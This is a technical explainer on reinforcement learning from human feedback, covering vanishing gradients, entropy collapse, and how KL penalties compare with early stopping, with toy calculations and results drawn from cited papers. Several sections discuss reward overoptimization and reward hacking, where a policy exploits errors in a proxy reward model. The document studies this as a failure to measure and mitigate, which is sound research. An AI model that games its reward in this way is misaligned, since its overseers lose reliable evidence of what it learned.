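If we follow the exact gradient in very small steps, B's probability passes its share under π*, 0.315, when C's has only reached 0.02. B then peaks at about 0.41, with C still below 0.05 and J already at about 70 per cent of its possible gain. C eventually catches up and B falls back, but a run that stopped at the peak would have given B too much probability and C less than a fifth of its share.

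Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes C even harder to learn. A sampled response y with advantage A pushes its own logit by A(1 − π(y)) and the logit of every other response y′ by −A π(y′). If the baseline is the group's mean reward, the advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on the logit of any unsampled response cancel. About 92 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no C. An update on one of those groups can still change C's probability, because the other probabilities change and all responses share the network's weights, but the update does not depend on C's reward.

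### When every likely response scores the same

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result for models that write one token at a time. Let V(x) be the expected reward on prompt x, and let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the current policy's responses to it. With rewards between −1 and 1,

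‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the response length in tokens and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. If σ is small, the expected gradient on that prompt is small too.

The single-token case shows why. The sizes of the pushes add up to the reward's average distance from its mean, which can't exceed its standard deviation, σ. In the toy case, the sizes total 0.198 and σ is 0.343.

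The bound doesn't depend on the mean reward, so the gradient can vanish on a prompt where the policy does badly. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the push toward success is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. On a prompt with only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, raising p to 0.5 takes about 76 times as long from 0.001 as from 0.1.

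PPO has the same problem. Razin and colleagues showed that its gradient differs from the ordinary one by an amount that depends on the distance between the current and old policies, which is zero at the start of every iteration. Adam doesn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with a small σ still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

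A vanishing gradient is weak evidence that the policy has converged to the optimum, π*. The gradient is zero at π* because all responses to a prompt have the same reward after the KL penalty is subtracted. But it is also close to zero on a stalled prompt, where only the likely responses have similar penalized rewards and a rare response may have a much higher one.

Razin and colleagues measured how common such prompts are in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the starting model's responses earned low and nearly identical rewards. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the model often continued the passage instead of answering.

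PPO changed the reward less on prompts with a small initial σ. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between initial σ and the size of the reward change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB film reviews, where most prompts with a small σ already had a high reward, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

These correlations could reflect poor sampling instead of small expected gradients. To test this, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained models to spread their probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a label outside that set for some examples. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while models learned them quickly with supervised training. Better sampling alone would therefore not stop learning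 from stalling on such prompts.

On NarrativeQA, PPO reached a training reward of 0.101 with default settings. The usual adjustments, a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature or an entropy bonus, lowered the reward at every value tested. After initial supervised fine-tuning, PPO reached 0.537. Supervised training on 1 per cent of the labelled prompts, for 40 per cent of the usual steps, was enough for PPO to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after full supervised training. Most RLHF runs start from a supervised fine-tuned model, so learning probably stalls on fewer prompts in those runs than in these experiments.

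### Accurate reward models that slow training down

A learned reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rare, but likely responses can still get similar scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that as the average reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. The result includes the KL penalty and applies to any reward, including the one the reward model approximates.

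Reward models are usually measured by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy is separate from reward variance. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, in which case the policy learns very slowly.

The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and the RLOO algorithm, with an existing reward model as the true reward. Five new reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other text. A sixth ranked all responses perfectly but gave them scores that were closer together. On a common scale, the variance of the scores was 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models and 0.11 for the sixth.

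After one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately extreme. The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on some learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the less accurate models reached their limit sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

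A low-variance reward affects the distance to π* in two ways. It slows training, which widens the optimality gap. It also brings π* closer to the reference policy, because π* depends on r/β. Halving all the rewards, for example, has the same effect on π* as doubling β. A policy that barely moved under such a reward model may therefore have started closer to π*.

The same work found that the best reward model differed between language models, because reward variance depends on which responses the policy is likely to produce. A reward model can therefore become less effective for training during a run, as the policy concentrates on responses with similar scores.

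### Groups with identical rewards

In GRPO, a prompt gives exactly zero gradient from the reward when all its sampled responses earn the same reward. For right-or-wrong rewards and G responses per prompt, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each response succeeds with probability p, the chance that all the responses in a group of G = 8 earn the same reward is under 1 per cent at p = 0.5, 43 per cent at p = 0.1 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that changing the baseline doesn't help, because any baseline computed from the group itself gives zero advantage when the rewards are equal. PPO's critic can give nonzero advantages in such a group, but if every possible response earns the same reward, their effect averages out to zero.

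GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation corrects only a little of the imbalance. It raises the advantage of a lone success among eight responses from 0.88 to about 2.6, but most groups on a hard prompt contain no success to amplify. On average, the push toward success is still about 18 times larger when the success probability p is 0.5 than when it is 0.01, compared with 25 times without the division.

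*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this pattern as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. This may use compute efficiently, but it can leave the policy far from π* on hard prompts. With β = 0.05, if the reference policy solves a problem once in a million tries, π* solves it 99.8 per cent of the time. Yet a run that samples the problem 80 times will almost certainly produce no correct solution. Without one, only the KL penalty acts on that prompt, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference.

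Some methods avoid wasting compute on these groups but don't help the model learn from their prompts. DAPO discards the groups and samples other prompts, while GRESO predicts which prompts to skip before sampling any responses. Another method, RL-ZVP, builds nonzero advantages from the entropy of each token, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026). This restores a gradient, but the gradient doesn't come from differences in reward, so it may not lead toward π*.

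Prompts on which every attempt fails seem to matter most. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of such prompts correlated at −0.86 with relative performance across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a better model fails completely on fewer prompts.

Learning to solve easy problems can also make a model less able to solve other, hard ones, as *POPE* (2026) reports. The paper's remedy is to start the model's attempts at hard problems from part of a human-written solution and mix these with unaided attempts. With this help, the model succeeds often enough to produce a gradient, and much of the gain carried over to unaided attempts.

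### Early successes and the loss of entropy

The factor π(y) in the softmax gradient also creates a feedback loop. A good response that is already common gets a large update, so it becomes more common and is sampled even more often. Alternatives are then sampled less often, which makes it harder to discover whether any of them has a higher reward.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived how this affects entropy. For one small step of the ordinary policy gradient with learning rate η, the change in entropy is approximately

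−η Cov(log π(y), π(y) A(y))

where the covariance runs over responses drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when likely responses have high advantages and rises when the good responses are rare. In the toy case it rises at first, because the common response A is the worst one. In Cui and colleagues' experiments the covariance stayed positive throughout training, since the answers a model favours on problems it can partly solve tend to be right.

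They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the loss of entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Performance R and entropy H closely followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

with a and b fitted to each run. When H reaches zero, R reaches its predicted ceiling of b − a. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of Qwen2.5 runs predicted the next 200 with an average error of about 1 percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, followed the same curve.

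The successful prediction shows that the relation is regular, but not that lost entropy causes the plateau, because two quantities that change quickly and then level off together can fit a smooth curve for many reasons. Cui and colleagues caution that other researchers saw different patterns with other models, and when training used responses that the policy had not produced. Without a KL penalty, the objective does not reward the policy for preserving entropy. Losing entropy is harmful when the policy settles on its early successes before it has found better responses.

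Interventions are better evidence. Cui and colleagues found that a few tokens accounted for most of the fall in entropy. The 0.02 per cent of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of high-covariance tokens. KL-Cov penalizes the highest-covariance tokens for moving away from the old policy. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over seven mathematics benchmarks.

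| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clip limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

GRPO therefore levelled off below what was achievable with the same model, data and reward. A general entropy bonus gave no such gain. Small weights had little effect, a large weight made entropy explode, and the weight that stabilized entropy didn't improve performance. A KL penalty toward the reference policy also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy.

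Later work has found other ways past the plateau. In one comparison from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's entropy collapsed after about 175 steps, and its test score stopped rising at about that point. A method that adjusted its entropy bonus during training kept improving. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) loosened PPO's clip for rare tokens and tightened it for common ones. Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way averaged 38.5 per cent on seven mathematics contests, compared with 28.5 with GRPO and 30.6 with DAPO. Entropy settled at a moderate level under the new method, while it fell to nearly zero under GRPO and kept growing under DAPO.

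High entropy can also harm learning. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that too much randomness hides the learning signal in noise, and found that raising the upper clip limit prevented entropy collapse but not a later stall. When Cai and colleagues let probabilities rise much more easily than they could fall, entropy rose sharply and accuracy on the 2024 AIME dropped from 43.8 to below 29 per cent.

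The level of entropy also does not reliably indicate how good a policy is. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early on and still scored 71 per cent on a mathematics benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov's accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. The model's responses had grown to the length limit and almost none contained a final answer, so in nearly every group all the responses failed. Most updates then carried no signal from differences in reward, and the run never recovered.

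### Setting the starting probability by hand

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested directly how much the starting probability matters. The task was to produce one film quotation, and the reward was zero unless the response contained it exactly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often (the "boosted" model) and another to avoid it. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples in which the boosted and unmodified models produced the quotation, before and after reinforcement learning.

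| Model | Boosted: before | Boosted: after | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 100.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 | 99.6 | 3.52 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 | 98.7 | 0.48 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 | 92.5 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

All the suppressed models stayed at zero. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. If training had stopped at step 40, the quotation would have looked unlearnable. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, was the least able to learn the quotation without help, so starting probability mattered more here than size.

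The outcome depends on more than the starting probability. On a problem from the 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a success rate of 3.9 per cent, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate on the quotation, but reached only 10.2 per cent when the reward depended only on the final answer. With partial credit for five intermediate steps, it reached 92.2 per cent. Partial credit gives different scores to different failed attempts, which raises the reward variance among responses the model already produces. It also changes the objective, so the two runs had different optima.

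Even with partial credit, none of the suppressed model's 128 answers was correct, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. A response earns 0.6 for completing all five steps without the right answer, or for answering 118 instead of 117. The policy may have settled on responses that all scored 0.6, which would have left almost no gradient toward the correct answer.

### Too little movement and too much in the same run

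Clay and colleagues also trained models on random rewards that did not depend on the response. Every response then has the same expected reward, so π* is the reference policy for any positive β. Sampling noise still moved the policy, much further on some kinds of prompt than on others. When they trained an OLMo 3 model this way on 100 mathematics prompts, its entropy fell slightly and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 86 to about 32 per cent. Its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following changed by only 2 or 3 points.

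One run can therefore fall short of π* on some prompts and overshoot it on others, and an average can hide both errors. Suppose that β = 0.05 and that the starting success rate is 30 per cent on half the prompts (the easy ones) and 0.1 per cent on the rest (the hard ones). The optimum is 1.2 nats from the reference policy on the easy prompts, where it keeps the original variety of correct answers, and 6.9 nats on the hard ones. Suppose also that training leaves the policy unchanged on the hard prompts and, on each easy prompt, collapses it onto one correct answer that had a starting probability of 1 per cent. The trained policy's divergence from the reference policy is then zero on the hard prompts and 4.6 nats on the easy ones.

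The policy has made no progress on the hard half of the prompts, and on the easy half its divergence is almost four times the optimum. The average divergence, 2.3 nats compared with 4.1 at the optimum, therefore gives the misleading impression that the policy is a little over halfway there. The optimality gap is 0.65 on the hard prompts and 0.17 on the easy ones. A larger update budget would help with the easy prompts only if the KL penalty, or fresh samples of the abandoned answers, restored variety to the policy's answers.

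## When stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty

A run that stops short of the optimum for its own β can end exactly at the optimum for a larger β. This happens if every update changes the log-probabilities of responses in proportion to their rewards. The policy then passes through the KL-regularized optima in order of decreasing β, starting from very large values, and the stopping time determines where it ends. PPO's updates don't have this form. In the best-known experiment, early stopping and a KL penalty were equivalent by one measure but not by another.

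### Effective β along the ideal path

In the earlier example of a moving anchor, each iteration maximized expected reward minus a penalty for divergence from the old policy, π_t, with no penalty toward the reference policy. If the coefficient of that penalty is 1/η, the exact solution is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η r(y))

where ∝ means "proportional to". Optimization theorists call this update mirror descent. If each response has its own logit, it is also one step of the natural policy gradient with learning rate η. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, not by how much it changes the weights.

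Starting from the reference policy and repeating the update t times gives

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(ηt r(y))

This is the formula for π* with an effective β of 1/(ηt). With η = 0.1, ten steps in the toy case reach the optimum for β = 1, about (0.739, 0.201, 0.061), even though the objective has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

With a penalty, the reward after deduction is r − β log(π_t/π_ref), and the natural-gradient step becomes

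π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) × π_ref^(ηβ) × exp(ηr)

If π_t is proportional to π_ref exp(c_t r), then π_{t+1} has the same form, with

c_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ) c_t + η

Starting from c_0 = 0, the exponent on reward after t steps is

c_t = (1/β) (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)

and the effective β is 1/c_t. It approaches the nominal β from above. If η = 1/β, a single step reaches π*.

In the toy case with β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, ten steps give an exponent of 0.80 and an effective β of about 1.25. The policy is then (0.782, 0.175, 0.043). J has risen by 44 per cent of the available gain, but the policy's divergence from the reference policy is 0.07 nats, less than 8 per cent of the optimum's 0.92.

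The penalty changes only how fast training moves along the path and where it ends. Every policy on the path is the optimum for some β, so penalized and unpenalized runs that stop at the same divergence produce the same policy. The table gives the effective β for η = 0.1.

| Steps | No penalty | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
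| 100 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

For the first 20 steps, a run with β = 0.05 is almost indistinguishable from a run with no penalty. The penalty starts to matter when ηβt approaches 1. A run that ends well before then would have produced nearly the same policy without the penalty, so when β is small and the run is short, the stopping time, rather than the penalty, limits how far the policy moves.

In Song and Zhu's safety task, the fitted effective β was 3.04 times the nominal value. On the ideal path, that ratio corresponds to ηβt of about 0.4, which gives a rough idea of how far one real run got. On that path, each round would have needed nearly six times as many steps to bring the exponent to 90 per cent of its final value.

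### Results on regularized policy iteration

These formulas describe simple cases of regularized policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it under a penalty. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) wrote iterative policy optimization as mirror descent. In *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) proved how fast natural policy gradient converges when the objective rewards entropy. Adding β log π_ref to their reward turns the entropy term into a KL penalty toward the reference policy. For a single decision, the largest error in any log-probability shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηβ)^t, up to a constant factor. They extended the result to sequences of decisions, where the number of iterations needed still grows in proportion to 1/(ηβ).

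*Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021) covers a wider class of penalties, including KL divergence from a reference policy. Its update applies the penalty to the new policy instead of the current one. This changes the factor (1 − ηβ) to 1/(1 + ηβ), which allows any positive learning rate. In the toy case, ten steps then give an effective β of 1.30 instead of 1.25. When the value estimates are inexact, the policy still approaches the optimum at the same rate until the remaining gap reaches a level set by the estimation errors.

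*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) makes the converse point that, when the penalty coefficient β is large, the regularized optimum amounts to a single natural-gradient step from the reference policy with learning rate 1/β.

In practice, each update relies on a noisy estimate of the reward or value. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) showed that a KL penalty toward the previous policy implicitly averages the value estimates from successive iterations. The policy's exponent after t steps contains the sum of these estimates, and *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) points out that their errors are therefore averaged too. As a result, a policy stopped after many small steps is less noisy than one that reached the same effective β in a few large steps.

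### Why PPO leaves the path

Cen and colleagues describe PPO as a generalization of natural gradient methods, and PPO is designed to keep each new policy near the old one. But PPO takes a few ordinary gradient steps on a clipped objective, whereas the natural gradient cancels the factor π(y) that weights ordinary gradients toward responses that are already common.

In the toy case, the first natural-gradient step raises the log-odds of C against A twice as much as the log-odds of B against A, because C's reward is twice B's. The first ordinary gradient step on the logits raises C's log-odds against A only two-thirds as much as B's.

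The next table compares policies on the ideal path with policies that follow the exact ordinary gradient in very small steps, with no penalty.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal path, effective β = 1.25 | 0.782 | 0.175 | 0.043 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary gradient, same reward | 0.756 | 0.227 | 0.017 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Ideal path, β = 0.5 (π*) | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
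| Ordinary gradient, same KL | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.023 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

No single effective β describes the ordinary-gradient policies. In the second row, the change in B's log-odds matches an effective β of 0.9, while the change in C's matches 2.8. By the fourth row, the policy has as much KL as π*, but most of it comes from the change in B.

With the penalty at β = 0.5, ordinary gradients would eventually reach π* as well. So with ordinary gradients, a converged penalized run and an unpenalized run stopped at the same divergence produce different policies, and the penalized one gets higher reward.

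Cen and colleagues plotted the same contrast for three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the natural gradient took a visibly more direct route to the optimum. Zhan and colleagues cite a proof that ordinary softmax gradients can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states, while natural-gradient methods are almost unaffected by the size of the problem.

The toy case leaves out the shared weights, sampling noise and Adam's rescaling involved in training a language model, so it can show only that the equivalence may fail and in which direction. Finding out how much it fails in a real run requires measurements from that run.

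### An experiment with a known true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the KL penalty in PPO training and tracked two rewards: the proxy reward, which training optimized, and the gold reward, which stood in for what people want. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to compute the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

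The policies were GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations, and the prompts were a broad range of written instructions. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty. The penalty experiment varied only the penalty coefficient, with both the policy and the proxy model at 1.2 billion parameters.

Gold reward first rose and then fell as a policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

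- reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)
- best-of-n sampling: d (a − b d)

The constants a and b differ between methods. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). For larger proxy models, a stayed about the same and b fell, so the peak was higher and came at a larger d. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. More comparison data also helped, although proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

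The penalty coefficient had no visible effect on the curve of gold reward against KL, and runs with a penalty settled at some point along that curve. Gao and colleagues therefore described the penalty's effect on gold reward as akin to early stopping. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL as a penalized one would have given the same gold reward.

At the same KL, however, penalized runs earned more proxy reward on average than unpenalized runs. Since the same reward model scored both, they must have produced different policies, an inference that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also draws.

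### What the KL curves reveal

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The ideal path predicts this. Replacing β by 1/(ηt) in the earlier estimate for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ gives

KL(π_t‖π_ref) = σ²η²t²/2

With a penalty, the right-hand side becomes σ²c_t²/2, which levels off sooner when β is larger. Gao and colleagues saw the KL converge in the runs with higher penalties, while at lower penalties it was still increasing at the end of training.

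Quadratic growth in KL is only weak evidence that a run followed the ideal path, because any steady drift produces it, including drift that doesn't increase reward.

A comparison with best-of-n sampling suggests that PPO could have reached the same reward with much less drift. Best-of-n's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 responses scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and no policy at that divergence can average more than 3.44. Best-of-n is therefore close to the frontier, the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence, and every policy on the ideal path lies on that frontier. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the reward and to over-optimize it, which puts PPO's policies well below the frontier.

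"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize, since a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward. Best-of-n sampling and PPO looked much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher gold peak.

### Same distance and gold reward, different policies

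The toy case can reproduce the pattern in the penalty experiment. Suppose the proxy scores A and B correctly but gives C a reward of 2 when its gold reward is 1.34. At a KL of 0.92 nats, π* for β = 0.5 and the stopped ordinary-gradient policy then have the same gold reward, 0.66, but the proxy reward is 0.83 for π* and 0.68 for the stopped policy. Despite their equal gold reward, π* produces C in about a quarter of its responses and the stopped policy in about one in 43.

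The value of 1.34 was chosen to produce that match, so the match holds at only one distance. In the experiment, the gold curves overlapped over a range of distances. That would be a surprising coincidence if the extra proxy reward came from responses that were partly better, but it is easier to explain if nearly all of it came from errors in the reward model.

Noise could also give a penalized run more proxy reward than an unpenalized run at the same KL. Suppose each update's reward estimates contain independent errors, which move the policy without improving it. The penalty multiplies the effect of past updates by 1 − ηβ at every step. Later updates restore the part due to reward, because the reward stays the same, but their errors are independent of the old ones. Once a penalized run converges, its accumulated error has about half the variance of the error in an unpenalized run with the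 same exponent on reward. Less of its KL comes from noise, so it can get more proxy reward at the same total KL.

Gao and colleagues looked for an explanation in what they describe as PPO's implicit penalty on KL(π_old‖π), which limits how fast the policy changes and so makes its distance from the starting policy grow much more slowly. They did not know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. On the ideal path, it would make no difference at a given distance from the starting policy, because a penalty toward the old policy only sets the step size η.

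Part of the puzzle comes from measuring overoptimization as the gap between proxy and gold reward. If two runs have the same gold reward at the same KL, the one with more proxy reward has the larger gap. An unpenalized run can therefore appear to over-optimize less simply because it optimizes the proxy less efficiently. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but may require more steps. The experiment supports the claim about steps, but its proxy–gold gaps contradict the claim about overoptimization.

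When readers asked about the result, the researchers gave several answers that limit what one can conclude from it:

- They had judged the overlap between the gold curves by eye.
- Some other hyperparameter settings had not produced the overlap, though they had also seen it in other environments. They were less confident in this finding than in the rest of the paper.
- They had no data to hand on the KL divergence between a penalized policy and an unpenalized one stopped at the same distance from the start.

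The divergence between the early-stopped policy and the KL-penalized policy is missing. It would have been the most direct test of whether the two methods have the same effect, because two policies that are each 10 nats from the reference can be nearly identical or have almost nothing in common.

They guessed that penalized runs earn extra proxy reward because these runs take many more steps to reach a given KL, and the additional steps exploit the reward model further. They thought the effect might disappear with better reward models. The equivalence on gold reward should then weaken too. If the proxy were perfect, any additional proxy reward at the same KL would be additional gold reward, and a penalized run would be better than a stopped one. When software checks the answers, the proxy is often close to the gold reward, so the experiment gives little reason to expect equivalence there.

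The paper relies on the equivalence to explain why larger policies did not over-optimize more. It uses Korbak and colleagues' interpretation of π* as a Bayesian posterior. That interpretation concerns runs with different penalties, and the paper extends it to unpenalized runs by arguing that the two are equivalent in its setting. This extension requires the policies themselves to be similar, which equal gold reward does not establish.

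### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments are relevant but don't repeat the original comparison. The reward–KL curves from Brown and colleagues, for example, show only the end of training, so they include no runs stopped early to compare with penalized ones.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared early-stopped runs with and without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the AlpacaFarm instructions with a variant of GRPO that takes one update per batch, so PPO's clip had no effect. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. They used each run's win rate during training to decide when to stop it. The table gives the percentage of wins against the dataset's reference responses.

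| Model | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The two middle columns show that the KL penalty added 4 to 9 points at every size, so early stopping did not replace it in these runs. At 0.5 billion parameters, the unpenalized run did no better than the starting model. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty because the researchers searched over several values of β. Results also varied between repetitions. With three different starting models and reward models at 1.5 billion parameters, the KL-penalized runs had win rates of 25, 28 and 39 per cent. Because the stopping rule used the win rate, the runs may also have ended at different distances from the reference policy.

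In the last column, a penalty on the size of the gradient replaces the KL penalty. It steers training toward regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward, and Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models tend to be more accurate there. This penalty does not involve the starting policy, yet it gave the best win rate at all three sizes.

Their second experiment, on Reddit summaries, followed the design of Gao and colleagues more closely, using a large reward model as the gold standard. One set of runs kept a fixed reference policy, and another reset the reference to the current policy every 200 steps. By the compounding rule, k rounds with coefficient β have the same optimum as one run with β/k. The researchers compared a run at β = 0.3 with resets to a run at β = 0.06 without resets at step 1,200, where they expected the two to match.

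The proxy rewards were indeed similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. For Pythia-1B, resets also gave a higher gold reward at a given KL than any fixed penalty tested. After tuning, resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for Pythia-1B, from 68.5 to 76.4 for Pythia-2.8B and from 54.1 to 70.2 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell slightly, from 82.5 to 82.0. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

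Gold reward in these runs therefore depended on more than the distance from the starting policy. Extra steps also played a different role from the one Gao and colleagues had guessed. Within each round, the gradient shrank after the proxy reward had levelled off, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Longer rounds gave a better tradeoff between gold reward and KL. In this experiment, continuing to train at a nearly constant proxy reward seems to have reduced exploitation rather than increased it.

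*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise found that distance from the starting policy alone poorly predicts overoptimization. At every KL penalty coefficient it tested, gold reward rose consistently only near the starting policy. Keeping the policy within the range of responses in the reward model's training data avoided overoptimization at larger divergences. A KL penalty and early stopping both control how far a policy moves, without accounting for whether the reward model is reliable on the text the policy then produces.

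Some of the difference in gold reward between the two runs in the reset experiment could come from different optima. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the course of training, since the compounding rule gives both runs the same optimum. But the rule assumes that training maximizes reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref), and they put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO usually does, where the penalty's gradient is generally that of a different objective. In the toy case with GRPO's usual estimator, two rounds at β = 0.5 converge to about (0.05, 0.02, 0.94), while one run at β = 0.25 converges to (0.11, 0.02, 0.87).

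## What happens without the penalty and with longer training

A trained policy may be close to its reference because the KL penalty holds it there, or because training ended before the policy had moved far. Researchers can test these explanations by removing the penalty or training for longer. The toy case shows that the effect of each change depends on the other. The table gives the divergence from the reference policy, in nats, for policies on the ideal path with η = 0.1.

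| | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| No penalty | 0.12 | 4.60 |

After ten steps, the policies trained with and without the penalty are both near the reference, mainly because the run is short. After 100 steps, the penalty makes a fivefold difference in how far the policy is from the reference. So if an unpenalized run ends close to its reference, the penalty was unnecessary for a run of that length but might still matter in a longer one.

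### A penalty of 0.001

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues nearly removed the penalty by setting β = 0.001. They used PPO to train Anthropic's models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. They wrote that the penalty probably had "a very minor impact" during most of training, since the divergence was typically below 100 nats, and that it might be "wholly unnecessary".

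The numbers support them. At 100 nats the deduction is 0.1 points of reward. Their reward model is calibrated so that people have a 73 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scoring response when it leads by one point, and a 52.5 per cent chance when it leads by 0.1.

In their training curves, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL(π‖π_ref). If the slope of that line is s, one more nat at a divergence of K adds s/(2√K) to the reward, and the penalty stops the policy only when this gain has fallen to β. Even if the first 100 nats added just one point, which makes s equal to 0.1, the penalty would not stop the policy until 2,500 nats. That is at least 25 times as far as these runs typically went, so something other than the penalty determined where they ended.

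For a small change in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change while reward grows in proportion to it, so reward should be proportional to √KL. Bai and colleagues observed this relation and suggested that the policy stays close to its starting point for most of RLHF training.

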